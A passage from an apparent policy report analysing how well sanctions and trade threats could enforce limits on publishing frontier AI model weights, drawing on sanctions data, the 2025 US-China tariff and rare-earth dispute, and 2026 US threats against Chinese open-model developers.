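
The problem is worst for recent cases, which are the most relevant to AI. About 95 percent of the sanctions imposed in the 2020s were still in place at the end of 2023. Sanctions imposed in the 2010s that have ended lasted 2.7 years on average, but this average excludes those still in place.

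Comparisons between goals are somewhat safer, provided that the shares of unfinished cases are similar. Among goals unrelated to security, the 305 demands to change a specific policy fail most often. A demand that China stop its companies from publishing frontier weights would probably belong to this category. The category is broad and doesn't account for how much the target values the policy, so its high failure rate doesn't necessarily contradict the usual advice to make demands narrow.

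Sanctions meant to prevent a war (154 cases) succeeded more often than those meant to end one (283 cases). This is mildly encouraging, because a limit on publishing a particular model is closer to prevention. But the database leaves out threats. The warnings to Putin in 2021 and 2022 were the most prominent recent attempt to prevent a war by economic means, and because these were threats, their failure does not by itself lower the success rate for prevention.

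### Tariffs and rare earths in 2025

The United States and China, whose economies were of similar size, each used economic pressure against the other. On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced a new tariff on Chinese goods, which the business publication China Briefing lists at 34 percent. This was added to a 20 percent tariff meant to make China stop supplying the chemicals used to make fentanyl. China matched the new tariff, and each government raised its rate twice more. When talks began in May, the American rate was 145 percent and the Chinese rate 125 percent, according to MLex's *China, US agree to slash 'reciprocal' tariffs to 10 percent* (2025).

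Pape would call much of this a trade war, but the fentanyl tariff came with a political demand, so it fits the TIES definition of a sanction.

In early April China also took a more targeted step, requiring export licences for seven of the 17 rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and arms. China mined more than 60 percent of the world's rare earths and produced 92 percent of the refined output, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Fortune (2025). The rule applied to exports to every country, but it affected American buyers most. Their imports of Chinese magnets fell to 46 tonnes in May, S&P Global reported. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that month for lack of rare earths, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*.

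On May 12, after talks in Geneva, both governments agreed to cut their tariffs. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) commits each of them to keep 10 points of its April tariff, suspend another 24 points for 90 days and cancel the later increases. Marx and Feng (2025), in *US and China announce a deal to cut tariffs*, report a new American base rate of 30 percent. China also promised to suspend or remove its other retaliatory measures, but magnets remained scarce. In late May the United States began to require licences for sales of chip-design software to China. It dropped the requirement in early July, after a further agreement on rare earths. That month, magnet exports to the United States were almost back to their 2024 average.

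The dispute escalated again in late September, when the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List's licence requirements to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On October 9 China announced much wider controls on rare earths and new controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, but he and Xi reached a truce in South Korea at the end of the month. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American account of the terms.

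| | American concessions | Chinese concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Cut the fentanyl tariff by 10 points; keep the higher April tariffs suspended until November 10, 2026 | Suspend retaliatory tariffs announced since March 4, 2025 |
| Export controls | Suspend the rule on companies owned by listed ones for a year | Suspend the October controls; issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
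| Companies and shipping | Suspend measures against Chinese shipping for a year | Suspend or remove retaliatory listings of American companies; end investigations of American chip firms |
| Other | None | Restrict exports of fentanyl ingredients; buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million a year until 2028 |

China's list of concessions is longer, but most of it reverses steps that China had taken in retaliation. Its promises on fentanyl, and on minerals it had controlled since 2023, went further. The list also comes from the American account of the deal. China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* notes that this account includes Chinese concessions missing from the first reports, and China in fact kept a 10 percent tariff on American goods. The most striking American concession concerned the rule on subsidiaries. The United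 States had presented its export controls as a matter of national security, but it suspended this one in a trade negotiation.

The truce has held, though neither side is satisfied. In February 2026 the emergency tariffs lapsed because the US Supreme Court had ruled them unlawful, and Trump replaced them with a temporary 10 percent tariff on all countries. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, extended the truce to January 10, 2027. ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports his view that China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. It also reports that Bessent had discussed a channel with Chinese leaders for communicating about serious AI incidents. A threat over model weights would therefore come during wider negotiations.

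China extended its side of the truce on November 9. It has suspended but not cancelled measures against 27 American firms, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), a Reuters report. EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) reports that on November 20, after Trump and Xi had met again, the US Trade Representative said China must ship more rare earths before Washington would consider a further extension.

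### How retaliation weakens a threat

Few countries could have retaliated as China did. When the United States raised tariffs on 176 exporters in 2025, retaliation was limited, with China the important exception, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. This fits earlier research, which found that countries with larger economies are more likely to answer sanctions with their own.

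Retaliation makes a threat less credible as well as more expensive. In the earlier invented example, carrying out a threat costs the sender $1 billion and its rival $3 billion. The sender counts half of its rival's loss as a gain, so it gains $1.5 billion and the threat is credible. If the rival retaliates, at a cost of another $1 billion to the sender and another $0.5 billion to itself, the sender's loss rises to $2 billion but its gain rises only to $1.75 billion. The sender would no longer carry out the threat, and a rival that can do the same calculation has no reason to give in.

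Mertens, in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, calculates from TIES that 21 percent of sanctions come from senders with fewer material resources than the target. He argues that targets are less likely to retaliate when an international organization backs the sanctions, because its support makes the sanctions look legitimate and other members more likely to join. China could veto any UN Security Council resolution against it in a dispute over Chinese models, so a sender would need the support of another organization.

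### When the sender gives up

In a 2020 article, Hana Attia, Julia Grauvogel and Christian von Soest distinguished sanctions that end because the target complies from those that end because the sender capitulates. Many cases fall in between, with each side giving something and the sender lifting its measures in stages. The Geneva agreement is hard to place because each government was both sender and target. The United States gave up most of its tariff within six weeks and at first received mainly an end to Chinese retaliation in return, so the agreement comes close to mutual capitulation.

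In 2023, José Caetano and two colleagues used the Global Sanctions Database to examine what predicts how sanctions end. Their competing-risks model treats a sanction in any given year as continuing, ending in compliance or ending in capitulation. Cases still in force therefore add information about how long targets and senders hold out, and the researchers do not have to call them successes or failures.

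According to Felbermayr and colleagues' summary of the results, targets were more likely to comply if they were politically volatile, democratic or relatively equal, and if the sanctions were financial or military. They were less likely to comply when the sender wanted a change of policy or regime. Senders were more likely to capitulate over trade sanctions and travel bans, and when their aim was to promote human rights. Democracy and openness to trade also made capitulation more likely.

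Most of this evidence suggests that a threat to withhold chips from China over model weights is less likely to work, because China is not a democracy, the demand is for a change of policy, and an export control is a trade sanction. These average relationships may not hold for such an unusual case, but the American record with China is also discouraging. Clinton gave up his tariff threat over human rights in 1994, and Trump's 145 percent tariff lasted about a month.

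Rising costs from an unrelated crisis can also make a sender ease its sanctions. In 2026 the American and Israeli war against Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. To limit the economic damage, the United States temporarily allowed purchases of Russian and even Iranian oil in May (Peez 2026, *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide*), although Russia had conceded nothing in return.

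### The split between the United States and Europe

The oil waiver angered European governments, and Peez sees it as part of a steep decline in cooperation. The joint sanctions on Iran before the 2015 nuclear agreement and on Russia in 2022 required a level of trust that he thinks is unlikely to return soon. Coalitions did much better than single senders in TIES, though this simple comparison probably overstates the benefit of having partners.

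He identifies two other conditions for success that are becoming harder to meet. American financial sanctions under several presidents have encouraged governments to use the dollar and American banks less, although this shift is slow. The Trump administration has also tended to pursue very broad goals, while the EU generally prefers narrow ones. Senders that want different things will find it hard to agree on when to lift sanctions. If only one of them lifts its sanctions, banks and companies that operate in both places may still avoid the target, which makes the promise of relief less valuable to it.

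Public opinion is not the main obstacle, at least for the sanctions against Russia. About 70 percent of EU citizens supported them in the spring of 2026, and 69 percent of Americans wanted to increase them. But EU sanctions need unanimous approval, and support was only about 30 to 45 percent in Cyprus, Greece, Bulgaria and Hungary.

A threat to cut off China's supply of computing power would also need the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, which supply much of the machinery for making advanced chips. Both countries would have to accept lost sales and possible Chinese retaliation to support an American policy on AI, a year or two after the United States had imposed tariffs on them too.

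### Weakening the target

The sanctions on Russia may still have been worthwhile, since they look considerably better when judged by how far they denied Russia goods and money. Russia's arms industry depended on imported chips and precision machine tools, and even reports of widespread smuggling suggest that Russia could not obtain as many foreign components as it had before the war. Putin has acknowledged the difficulty of obtaining them. Russia also lost the use of $300 billion in reserves, and it earned less on each barrel of oil it sold to India and China.

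National income is a poor measure of this damage because making shells and tanks raises it. The damage should be measured against what Russia could have done without sanctions, which nobody can observe. Peez thinks the Russian army is arguably fighting less effectively than it would without sanctions, and that people underrate such effects because they are harder to see than a change of policy.

Felbermayr and colleagues also argue that sanctions usually cost the sender little, so even a 30 percent chance of success may justify them, and that imposing them after a threat has failed makes the next threat more believable. If the sanctions on Russia have made any other government less willing to seize territory, that could matter more than their effect on the war. China may have become less willing to seize Taiwan as a result, but there is no reliable way to tell.

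Drezner accepts much of this but still considers the sanctions only modestly useful for denying Russia resources. Iran and North Korea replaced some of what Russia had lost, and most of Russia's economic strain came from the war itself. The argument about low costs also wouldn't apply to China, which can make sanctions expensive for the countries that impose them.

The 2025 tariffs are weak evidence that economic pressure can wear China down, since China kept its control over rare earths and got the United States to suspend an export rule. Export controls on chips are better evidence, because they did lasting damage to Huawei's phone business and have left Chinese AI developers short of computing power. Even so, the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the closed models in December 2026.

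Denial can also make coercion harder. Two months after the invasion, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said the United States wanted to see Russia weakened. A government that hears this has little reason to expect sanctions relief if it gives way. Beijing could draw the same conclusion about chip controls if it believes their purpose is to hold back China's AI industry regardless of which models its companies release.

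## 2025 and 2026: American threats against Chinese developers of open models

In July 2026, American officials threatened to sanction Chinese companies that develop open models. This is the closest precedent so far for enforcing a limit on release, but the officials objected to how the companies had built their models and did not ask them to stop publishing the weights.

### The Entity List decision of 2025

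In 2025 a committee of officials from several US departments approved adding more than 100 companies to the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. The Commerce Department had still not published the listings in June 2026, when Reuters revealed the decision in a story carried by Malay Mail, *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026).

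The reported complaints against DeepSeek were not about open weights. A senior State Department official had told Reuters that the company supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling their models.

According to the same story, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared escalating tensions with Beijing. By then China had shown that it could withhold rare earths, and the two governments had just agreed to a truce. The Entity List had gained no new names since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) warns that the list loses value when it stops growing, because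 networks that buy controlled goods keep switching to new intermediaries.

American officials apparently preferred to leave DeepSeek alone rather than risk deadlock with China, so they made no threat, as Drezner's model would predict. TIES would not record such a decision. A list of threats omits those that officials considered and dropped, so it makes senders look more willing to confront a large economy than they are.

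In 2025, officials who wanted to protect innovation from regulation blocked several other plans that came closer to penalizing open models themselves. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that treated Chinese open models as a risk to American supply chains, and security agencies considered an official warning about Chinese AI developers. These measures would have discouraged Americans from using the models, but Chinese companies could still have published them for everyone else.

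### Kimi K3 and the threats of July 2026

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on July 16, 2026. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. American companies were already switching to Chinese models because they cost less, so the announcement alarmed investors as well as officials.

The administration had already complained about distillation in April, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies of exploiting American models and singled out China (O'Brien 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Within a week of K3's appearance, the administration threatened sanctions.

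On July 20 Axios reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, and officials quickly distanced themselves from the report. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction the companies responsible, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

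On July 22 Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Kratsios also accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars Chinese companies from buying, and of using more of these chips in Thailand. Bessent wrote the same day that if Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

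Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Moonshot published K3's weights on Monday, July 27. That was eleven days after it unveiled the model and five days after the threats of July 22. Nobody in the American government had publicly asked Moonshot to withhold the weights, so the release may not have been an act of defiance, though the timing makes it look like one.

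Moonshot also had reason to doubt that the United States would act soon. Politico's sources said that as of July 22 the Commerce Department had no plan to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, and that senior officials had discussed the matter that Monday evening without seriously considering a full ban. In China, 观察者网's *白宫被警告：若封禁中国模型，硅谷百家企业瞬间完蛋* (2026) repeated this the next day. So four days before publication, Moonshot could have read that p, the chance that the sender would carry out its threat, was low.

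### What the officials demanded

Kratsios described ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation and condemned only the "large-scale, covert" kind. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration accepted small-scale or authorized distillation as a normal way to make cheaper, specialized models, but treated distillation as theft when a company did it on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts, or by evading access restrictions.

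The officials therefore wanted Chinese companies to stop covertly distilling American models and to stop using chips that the United States had barred them from buying. A company could have met both demands while publishing the weights of every model it made, and keeping its weights private would not by itself have met either demand.

No government is known to have publicly threatened sanctions against a state or company for publishing weights as such. The closest case was a private debate in Washington that summer. The New York Times reported that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had discussed measures against Chinese makers of open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarizes the options, which included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud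 companies doing business with these developers. Because these discussions were private, they gave the developers no demand to comply with.

Politicians who wanted a harder line did not ask for a limit on publication either. On July 29 Cotton (2026), a Republican senator from Arkansas, urged Lutnick to enforce strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, ban federal contractors from using Chinese models, and support American open models that could compete with them. The White House's AI framework relied on voluntary cooperation with developers and did not restrict open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The United States would have had trouble threatening China over the release of open models, which it allowed and encouraged at home.

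The evidence about K3 would not have supported a threat based on safety. In a joint evaluation published on July 23, American and British government testers found that its cyber capabilities were well below those of other frontier models. That finding does not show whether Moonshot had distilled Fable. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's systems.

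### Opposition from American companies

Nearly 200 American startups wrote to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios on July 22 to oppose a ban on Chinese open models. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) names the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton among the signatories. Suhail Doshi, founder of one of the startups, predicted that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business at once and force the rest to pay Anthropic. The letter, quoted in HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, asked for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide". The startups also pointed out that stopping Americans from downloading the models would not stop the models from spreading elsewhere.

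Larger companies joined them two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta and Palantir were among the firms behind a letter defending open weights, and that the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft shared it. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both had a role and that the United States needed a national framework. Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models that compete with Chinese ones.

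After the protests, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. People in the industry expected no harsh measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September, so diplomacy may have influenced the administration as much as lobbying did.

The exporters who lobbied against the tariff threat in 1993 were afraid of losing Chinese customers, whereas most of the startups were afraid of losing a cheap supplier. Cotton cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models. That seems high, but even a much lower figure would mean the threatened sanctions could hurt many American firms. This dependence grows with each strong model Chinese companies publish, so a sender that waits may do more harm to its own firms if it carries out the threat.

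### China's warning

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the threats on July 27, the day Moonshot published the weights. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), the ministry called the accusations baseless and an example of "AI hegemony". It argued that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and cited the startups' letter in support. It promised to take "all necessary measures" if the United States substantially harmed China's interests.

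The warning was vague, but China had carried out a similar one a month earlier. On June 22 it barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American companies, because the United States had expanded its list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) lists the ten, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies in an industry the United States was trying to rebuild.

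One could also code the exchange with China as the sender, demanding that the United States leave Chinese AI companies alone. The administration's retreat in August would then look like partial acquiescence. But reporters stressed the role of American lobbying in the retreat, and the United States did sanction some Chinese technology companies that autumn.

### The October sanctions

On October 19 the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury had convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI systems. The judge later threw out the espionage counts and gave Ding a one-year prison term, and federal prosecutors are trying to get those counts restored on appeal.

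ChinaTechNews' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), an Associated Press report, identifies the main target as Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding had founded. Ding had claimed that the company could reproduce Google's computing infrastructure for AI. The other targets were MiraclePlus, a startup investment programme that had taken a stake in Zhisuan, and three firms linked to MiraclePlus.

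The sanctions do not appear to have carried out Bessent's threat, though they came three months later and also concerned stolen intellectual property. They punished the theft of Google's files, which had led to charges in 2024, long before K3 existed. The State Department did not accuse the five companies of distillation or object to the publication of any model.

The United States also ordered its civilian agencies that month to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China condemned both measures and again promised unspecified action. The order takes some customers away from Chinese developers, but American agencies can choose what to buy without demanding anything of China, and this order is better understood as a security rule than as a sanction.

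Neither measure interrupted the publication of Chinese models. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro four days after the State Department's announcement and published the weights twelve days later.

### How TIES would classify the episode

The July threat would probably count as a case in TIES. Bessent, a senior official, named the country whose companies he blamed, the conduct he objected to and the measures he might take. The entry would have to list China as the target, even though Bessent was threatening companies.

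China did not acquiesce. It denied the accusation and promised nothing, and no developer is known to have agreed to stop distilling American models. The two governments could reach a settlement, since Xinhua's report mentions a channel for talks on AI between them, but they have announced no agreement on distillation.

If the case had to be closed in December 2026, the best description would be sender capitulation. The administration debated sanctions against the developers, met opposition and backed off without getting what it wanted. But Bessent never withdrew the threat, which depended on evidence of theft that the government might still produce. Under the rules of TIES, a case closes when nobody has mentioned sanctions for a year, so this one would remain open until at least July 2027. If the threat then lapsed, the outcome would still count as capitulation under the TIES definition.

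The other measures need separate decisions, because they had different targets and aims.

| Measure | What the United States wanted | Provisional classification |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List approvals, 2025 | No public demand | Not a case, because officials made no threat |
| Threats over distillation, July 2026 | An end to covert, large-scale distillation | Threat stage; unresolved, closest to sender capitulation |
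| Sanctions on five companies, October 2026 | Mainly to punish the theft of trade secrets | Imposition stage; unresolved, with no acquiescence |
| Rule on overseas computing power, November 2026 | To limit access to advanced chips | Denial, for which TIES has no outcome |

A coder who combined the July threats with the November rule could instead record that the United States moved from the threat stage to the imposition stage, because Kratsios had complained about chips in Thailand and the rule restricts that kind of access. But the rule covers Chinese companies in general, whether or not they distil American models, which is a reason to code the two separately.

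Even if distillation clearly fell, it would be hard to tell whether the threat was the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have been improving their defences, and a developer that can no longer collect enough answers from their models may look from outside like one that has chosen to stop. If the threat were instead meant to limit publication, its effect would be easier to judge, because no American company can stop a Chinese one from uploading its own weights.

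### The November rule and slower releases

American export controls had long stopped Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips, but not always from using them abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on where advanced chips could go, which left it unclear whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy these chips. According to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, one industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached such companies before new guidance closed the gap about a year later. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they were already running.

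A stricter Commerce Department rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licences and is meant to keep Chinese companies from using large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes the reported effects a week later.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not finished it. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had then hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it expected the interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

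These accounts come from anonymous sources, and companies facing a new restriction may have reason to exaggerate the harm. There is a little independent evidence that the rule reduced Chinese demand. Data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November. But rental prices also fall when new chips come into service.

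By a rough calculation, Moonshot's estimate would mean that the average gap between its latest open model and the best closed model grows by about three months. A company's latest model is on average three months old if it releases a major model every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. The estimate of three months assumes that each model trails the best closed model by the same amount on its release day. The gap for the best open model from any developer would grow by less, because other developers would release theirs in between.

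The delays are evidence of denial only if they last. Z.ai and Moonshot slowed down because they had, or expected to have, less computing power or less access to American models' answers. Neither is reported to have changed its policy on publishing weights. Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, four days after the rule took effect. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says the new model's design lets it match models three or four times as large.

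Chinese developers are also adapting to other chips, as Huawei did with its phones. Alibaba's cloud division made K3 run on Alibaba's own processors, and a system built on Huawei's Ascend chips can run it too. But running a model is easier than training one, and Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train K3.

The rule could make later coercion harder. The United States can no longer threaten to take away overseas computing power that it has already restricted, so C, the cost to the target of a new threat, is lower than it was in July. It could offer to restore access in return for a promise about model weights, but the reported terms do not link the two.

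### Beijing's own debate about restricting its models

China may limit the release of its best models even without sanctions. In June and early July 2026, officials led by the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of July 8, says the talks covered unreleased models. Two of its sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones.

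One source said that officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and limiting who could invest in AI start-ups. They had not decided the scope of any restrictions, which might apply only to future models. At a separate meeting in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the state could bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or confine them to domestic use.

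The July threats cannot have prompted these discussions, which began before Moonshot had even unveiled K3. Two of the sources said that Chinese officials were deeply worried about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and feared that Washington might use it against China. That fear would be a security motive, but it better explains why Beijing would want a comparable model than why it would keep Chinese models from foreigners. Restricting foreign access would not protect Chinese software from Mythos.

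Beijing's other actions fit better with a wish to keep valuable technology at home. In April Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In June it tightened its control over overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. It also investigated whether start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

American policy may still have influenced Beijing by example rather than by threats. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. Chinese officials could have concluded from this that a great power should guard its best models.

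Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, quoted in Shen (2026), thinks China may also judge open models too dangerous to release once their cyber and biological risks approach those of Mythos. Webster agrees that a cyber threat to China's own interests could change Beijing's mind. He thinks political dissent is less likely to do so, because the government already monitors online activity and the models have some political censorship built in.

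So far the talks have not stopped the releases. K3's weights appeared 19 days after the Reuters report, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's followed in November. Semafor reported that earlier in the summer a White House official had not ruled out executive action on Chinese open models, so action by either government remained possible.

If the United States threatened China over publication and Beijing then restricted its developers, the meetings of June 2026 would make the case harder to code, as India's earlier plans did in the food aid case of 1965. But Beijing's officials had only discussed restrictions, so the threat might still have led Beijing to impose them.

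## What the record predicts for a threat against releasing frontier weights

The American threats of July 2026 were not about the release of weights itself, so any forecast has to rely on disputes about other things. Several proposals for international AI agreements still rely on economic penalties, though with different assumptions about how much the penalties would achieve.

### Economic penalties in proposed AI agreements

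*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would have to license AI companies, large data centres and the development of frontier models, provisionally defined as those trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A company's licence could require it to follow guidance on sharing models, so the scheme could cover the publication of weights. Certified countries would stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries, and would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from those countries. Similarly, the US government can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight of them falls below international standards.

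Such an import ban would count as a sanction in TIES, because the excluded country could end it by changing its policy. If it applied to China, a strict ban could come close to an embargo on Chinese manufactured goods, because fewer and fewer of them will have supply chains without AI as Chinese factories adopt it. The United States threatened tariffs on that scale in 1993 and imposed them in April 2025, but backed down both times.

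The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods, has proposed a stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban all training above 10²⁴ operations and put large clusters of AI chips under supervision. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement. The training ban would also prevent the release of new models above that limit.

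If the council found a violation, it could "call for sanctions". Members would normally try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before sabotage or military attack. Scher and colleagues do not assume that the economic measures would be enough, noting that North Korea left the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. They also mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

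Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement without such switches between China and the NATO countries. A violation might lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, but Finke expects material penalties to have little influence on the great powers, which would comply mainly to protect their reputations. This view fits the historical record better than a plan that relies on trade penalties against China.

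The two later papers also disagree about how a country should leave an agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice, while Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing country would have to give up its advanced chips. Notice would do little if the agreement limited only publication, because the country's developers could upload everything they had withheld as soon as it left.

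### A rough estimate for four cases

None of these proposals includes an estimate of how often the penalties would work. A rough estimate is possible but requires a good deal of judgment.

The prediction should start from the success rate of threats, because sanctions that take a year to work come too late for the model in dispute. In Morgan and Kobayashi's count, targets gave in to 21 percent of threats. The estimate below starts at 20 percent and at first uses the same definition of success, so a six-month delay or the release of a weaker model would count as a success.

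A 20 percent chance equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The table multiplies these odds by a factor for each feature of the case and converts the result back into a percentage. A factor of 1 means the case is about as favourable on that feature as the average threat in TIES. The research usually supports the direction of a factor, but its size is a judgment.

| | US alone against China | US and China against a third state | Coalition against one exposed firm | China against a US developer |
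|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Demand | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dependence on the sender | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Conflict expectations | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Coalition | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Retaliation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Resulting chance | 8% | 53% | 75% | 4% |
| Plausible range (judgment) | 3–15% | 35–70% | 55–90% | 1–10% |

When the United States acts alone against China, it has the advantage of being able to make a perfectly clear demand. But Beijing values the spread of Chinese models, and Felbermayr and colleagues found that demands for a specific policy change fail more often than other demands unrelated to security. These effects are assumed to cancel out in the table. Chinese developers need American chips, but the United States has already restricted many of those chips, so it has less left to threaten. The factor for conflict expectations is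 only a little below 1 because Bapat and colleagues found no consistent effect of rivalry in the TIES data. The factor for retaliation is lower because China showed in 2025 that it could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

The third state in the next column is a hypothetical middle-sized country with one capable developer and no advanced chip industry. If the United States and China acted together, they could cut it off from most of the chips it needs and from two of the world's largest markets. The higher success rate of coalitions in TIES would more than double the odds, but the table multiplies them by only 1.5 because part of that advantage comes from greater economic damage, which the table already counts under dependence. The low end of the range is based on North Korea, which kept its weapons even though China and the United States both voted for UN sanctions against it.

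The estimate for an exposed firm relies more on examples such as Total and Allseas than on TIES. It assumes that the firm's own government stays out of the dispute. If the firm were Chinese and Beijing told it to publish, its chance of withholding the weights would fall towards the 8 percent in the first column.

China would have little direct leverage over an American developer such as Reflection AI, which works with US government agencies. It could withhold rare earths from the United States as a whole, a tactic that helped get an American export rule suspended in 2025. But the US government encourages American open models to counter Chinese ones, and would probably tell the developer to ignore the threat.

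Multiplying the factors treats them as separate, but they overlap. For example, a rival is more likely to retaliate, and a coalition makes the target more dependent. The results also depend on the starting rate, and using 30 percent instead of 20 would raise the four results to 13, 66, 84 and 6 percent. The order of the four cases is therefore more reliable than the numbers.

### When one release defeats the limit

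These figures are too high if the aim is to keep a capability out of public hands altogether, because the usual success rates count partial concessions as successes. If half of the concessions were partial, which is a guess, American threats would have about a 4 percent chance of stopping Chinese publication completely. For the third state, the chance would be about 26 percent.

The number of developers lowers the chance further. Suppose that n developers can each produce a model with the capability in question, and that a threat deters each of them with probability p. If their decisions are independent, the chance that it deters all of them is

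pⁿ

If a threat has an 80 percent chance of deterring each of five developers, independently of the others, its chance of deterring all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. At least one developer would therefore release its weights about two times out of three. To have an 80 percent chance of stopping all five, the sender would need about a 96 percent chance of deterring each one. With ten developers and the original 80 percent chance for each, the chance of deterring all of them falls to 11 percent.

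The number of capable developers has grown. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. By late 2026, at least three Chinese companies were publishing strong open models, and Amazon had just released its open model Ergo.

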